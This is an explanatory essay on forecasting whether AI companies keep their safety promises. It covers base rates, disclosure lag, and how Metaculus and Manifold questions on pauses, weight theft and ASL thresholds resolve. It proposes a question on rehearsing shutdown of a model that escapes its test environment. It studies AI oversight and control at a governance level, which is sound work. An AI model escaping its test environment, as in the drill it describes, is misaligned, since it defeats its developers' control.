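A forecaster risks discounting the same weakness twice. If her ratio comes from the track record of companies with a given published score, it already reflects the errors in those scores, so she should not shrink the score first. She should shrink it when the ratio describes companies whose true quality she knows, for instance because auditors have inspected them. She should also be careful about multiplying ratios from two assessments. Two independent ratios of 0.8 would lower a 30% probability to about 22%, but if the second group of assessors mostly read the same documents as the first, she should stay closer to 26%.

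A grade for the relevant domain will usually help more than the overall grade. For example, Anthropic has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. A forecaster who wants to know whether the next one will be on time could start from 59% (13/22), the estimate Laplace's rule gives from the Seoul record. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing is directly relevant. If such a grade were three times as common among companies that keep promises of this kind as among those that break them, the estimate would rise to 81%. The dates of Anthropic's earlier risk reports are public and would be even better evidence.

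### When a question depends on what becomes public

All this assumes that someone will eventually learn what happened. Whoever settles a question on a forecasting site has to answer "yes" or "no" using only what is public by then. If a certain kind of failure happens in 40% of cases and becomes public in time in half of those, the question resolves "yes" in 20% of cases.

Good forecasters learn to predict how questions resolve, because the site scores them on that. One who says 20% here will be perfectly calibrated, meaning that questions she gives 20% resolve "yes" a fifth of the time. But the failure itself happens in 40% of cases, so a reader who takes her 20% as the risk of failure will underestimate it by half. Of every 100 cases, 80 resolve "no", and the failure happened in 20 of those, so after a "no" there is still a 25% chance that it occurred.

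Readers also cannot work backwards from a forecast to the forecaster's view of the company. One forecaster may think that failures happen in 25% of cases and that 80% of them become public, while another thinks that failures happen in 80% of cases and that 25% of them become public. Both will forecast a 20% chance of a publicly known failure, despite having very different views of the company.

### What existing questions ask

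Most public forecasting questions about AI companies' conduct are on Metaculus, where people submit probabilities, or Manifold, where they bet play money. Metaculus' *Will the listed AI companies/labs practice implementing emergency response plans* (2023) covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with a deadline at the end of 2024. It resolved "no" for all three. A company can rehearse its emergency response without telling anyone, so this result is only weak evidence that none of them did.

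On Metaculus, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* whether any of three companies would pause a model after detecting dangerous capabilities. The question again resolved "no" for all three in January 2025, but an internal pause could easily stay hidden that long. For example, the public learned only in August 2026 that Anthropic had discarded three days of a model's training in February.

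Metaculus' *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee* concerns something outsiders can usually check, which makes the answer much more trustworthy. It resolved "yes" for OpenAI and "no" for the other two companies. But the answer is weaker evidence about risk, because a committee can exist and do nothing. The indicators used for grades involve the same tradeoff.

Some forecasting questions are explicitly about an announcement. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, which copies a Metaculus question, would resolve yes only if one of the companies announced before 2026 that it was pausing all training above a certain size and cited safety. A one-day pause was enough, but an unannounced pause would not have counted however long it lasted. The question is clear, but it would be a mistake to read its 4% as the chance that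 a company stops training because it is worried.

Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* resolves to yes only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses an attack by the end of 2026 and says it believes someone stole the weights of a proprietary model. In May 2026 the market price was 41%. One automated trader estimated the chance at 18% and another at about 25%, and the second noted that companies have a strong incentive not to disclose a breach. If companies disclosed half of all thefts by the deadline, an 18% chance of a disclosed theft would imply a 36% chance of a theft. An employee walking out with a copy might not count, since the question requires a cyberattack.

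Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* has more careful rules. It counts earlier thefts that someone attributes to Russia later, and it covers insiders who act for Russian interests. But a denial by the victim weighs heavily against a "yes", so the company with the most to lose from the truth has considerable influence over the answer.

Questions about whether something is missing can resolve incorrectly in the other direction. Metaculus' *Will there be a leading AI lab with no internal safety team* stood at 50% for 2026 at one point, and Metaculus later listed the 2026 part as resolved "yes". If the person settling such a question treats a lack of public evidence as proof that there is no team, a secretive company can produce a "yes" by saying nothing. *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025) has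 a similar problem, because a developer may have had its model tested under a confidentiality agreement. Forecasters gave this one 60% in October 2025.

A question's wording can also leave its answer uncertain after the relevant fact is public. Anthropic used to sort its models into AI Safety Levels, and ASL-3 covered those that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* required a statement "without hedging". In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without declaring that its model had crossed the threshold. Months later the market was still unresolved, at 89%.

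A newer question has the same problem. *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, from the forecasting service FutureSearch, gives a 78% chance of a "yes" before 21 May 2027. FutureSearch says Anthropic stated in a stock market filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The filing did not settle the question because it described the company as a whole and named no model, while the question requires a statement about a model or the activation of the next tier of safeguards. FutureSearch expects a risk report to document such safeguards, but warns that Anthropic, as a newly listed company, may call them something else. Much of the remaining 22% therefore reflects uncertainty about the terms Anthropic will use.

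### Rewriting a question

Some promises are too vague to turn into forecasting questions as written. *Where would good forecasts most help AI governance efforts* started as an attempt to ask whether companies would renege on their frameworks, but the frameworks contained phrases such as Anthropic's goal of making theft of the weights by certain attackers "unlikely", with no figure and no indication of who would judge. The post proposes counting the promise as broken if there are credible reports that Anthropic's leaders thought theft was not unlikely and then did nothing about it. Someone could at least apply this test, but it would catch a company only if its leaders' private doubts leaked.

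The question about emergency plans is easier to save. The original doesn't specify what kind of emergency the plan covers, and a meeting at which managers read it aloud might count as practice. A better version would be: "Will OpenAI rehearse shutting down a model that has escaped its test environment, at least once between 1 January and 31 December 2027?" It would come with these rules:

- Staff must actually cut off a running system, which may be a harmless stand-in. A discussion does not count.
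- The evidence must be a system card, a risk report, a public regulatory filing or a signed statement by an outside auditor, and it must give the month of the rehearsal.
- Evidence counts if it appears by 31 December 2028, a year after the last possible rehearsal.
- If an auditor reports that there was no rehearsal, the answer is "no". If nothing appears, the answer is "no public evidence".
- Each forecaster gives two probabilities, one that the rehearsal takes place and one that acceptable evidence of it appears in time.

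The extra year helps because facts about companies often come out late. In the earlier example, half of the failures became public by the deadline. If another 30% of them came out during the following year, the share of "yes" answers would rise from 20% to 32%, closer to the true 40%. Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?* used a similar rule. The date that counted was when the model finished training, regardless of when the news came out, and the rule included a six-month wait before resolving.

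A forecasting question that relies on a company's own assessment should name a second source in case the company changes or drops the first. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* relied on OpenAI's own score for model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act by itself. OpenAI replaced the framework behind that score in April 2025, while the question was still open, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. The question still resolved "yes".

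Asking for both probabilities shows where forecasters disagree, but the site can score only the second until somebody looks inside the company, so forecasters may answer the first carelessly. One remedy is to have a panel of judges estimate later, from everything known by then, whether the rehearsal took place. The question must make clear whether it asks for the probability of the event or for how the judges will vote. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, the average expert expected 23% of the expert panel to say that AI in 2030 best matched a "rapid" scenario, and the institute's report presented this figure as a probability. But an expert who is sure that 23 of 100 judges will choose "rapid" may also be sure that "rapid" will lose the vote. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

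Cancelling a question whenever no evidence appears, so that nobody loses points over a secret, would leave forecasters predicting only the cases that become public. If OpenAI publishes successful rehearsals and keeps quiet about years without one, nearly every remaining question would resolve "yes", and a forecast of 95% would be correct even if the company held a rehearsal one year in three.
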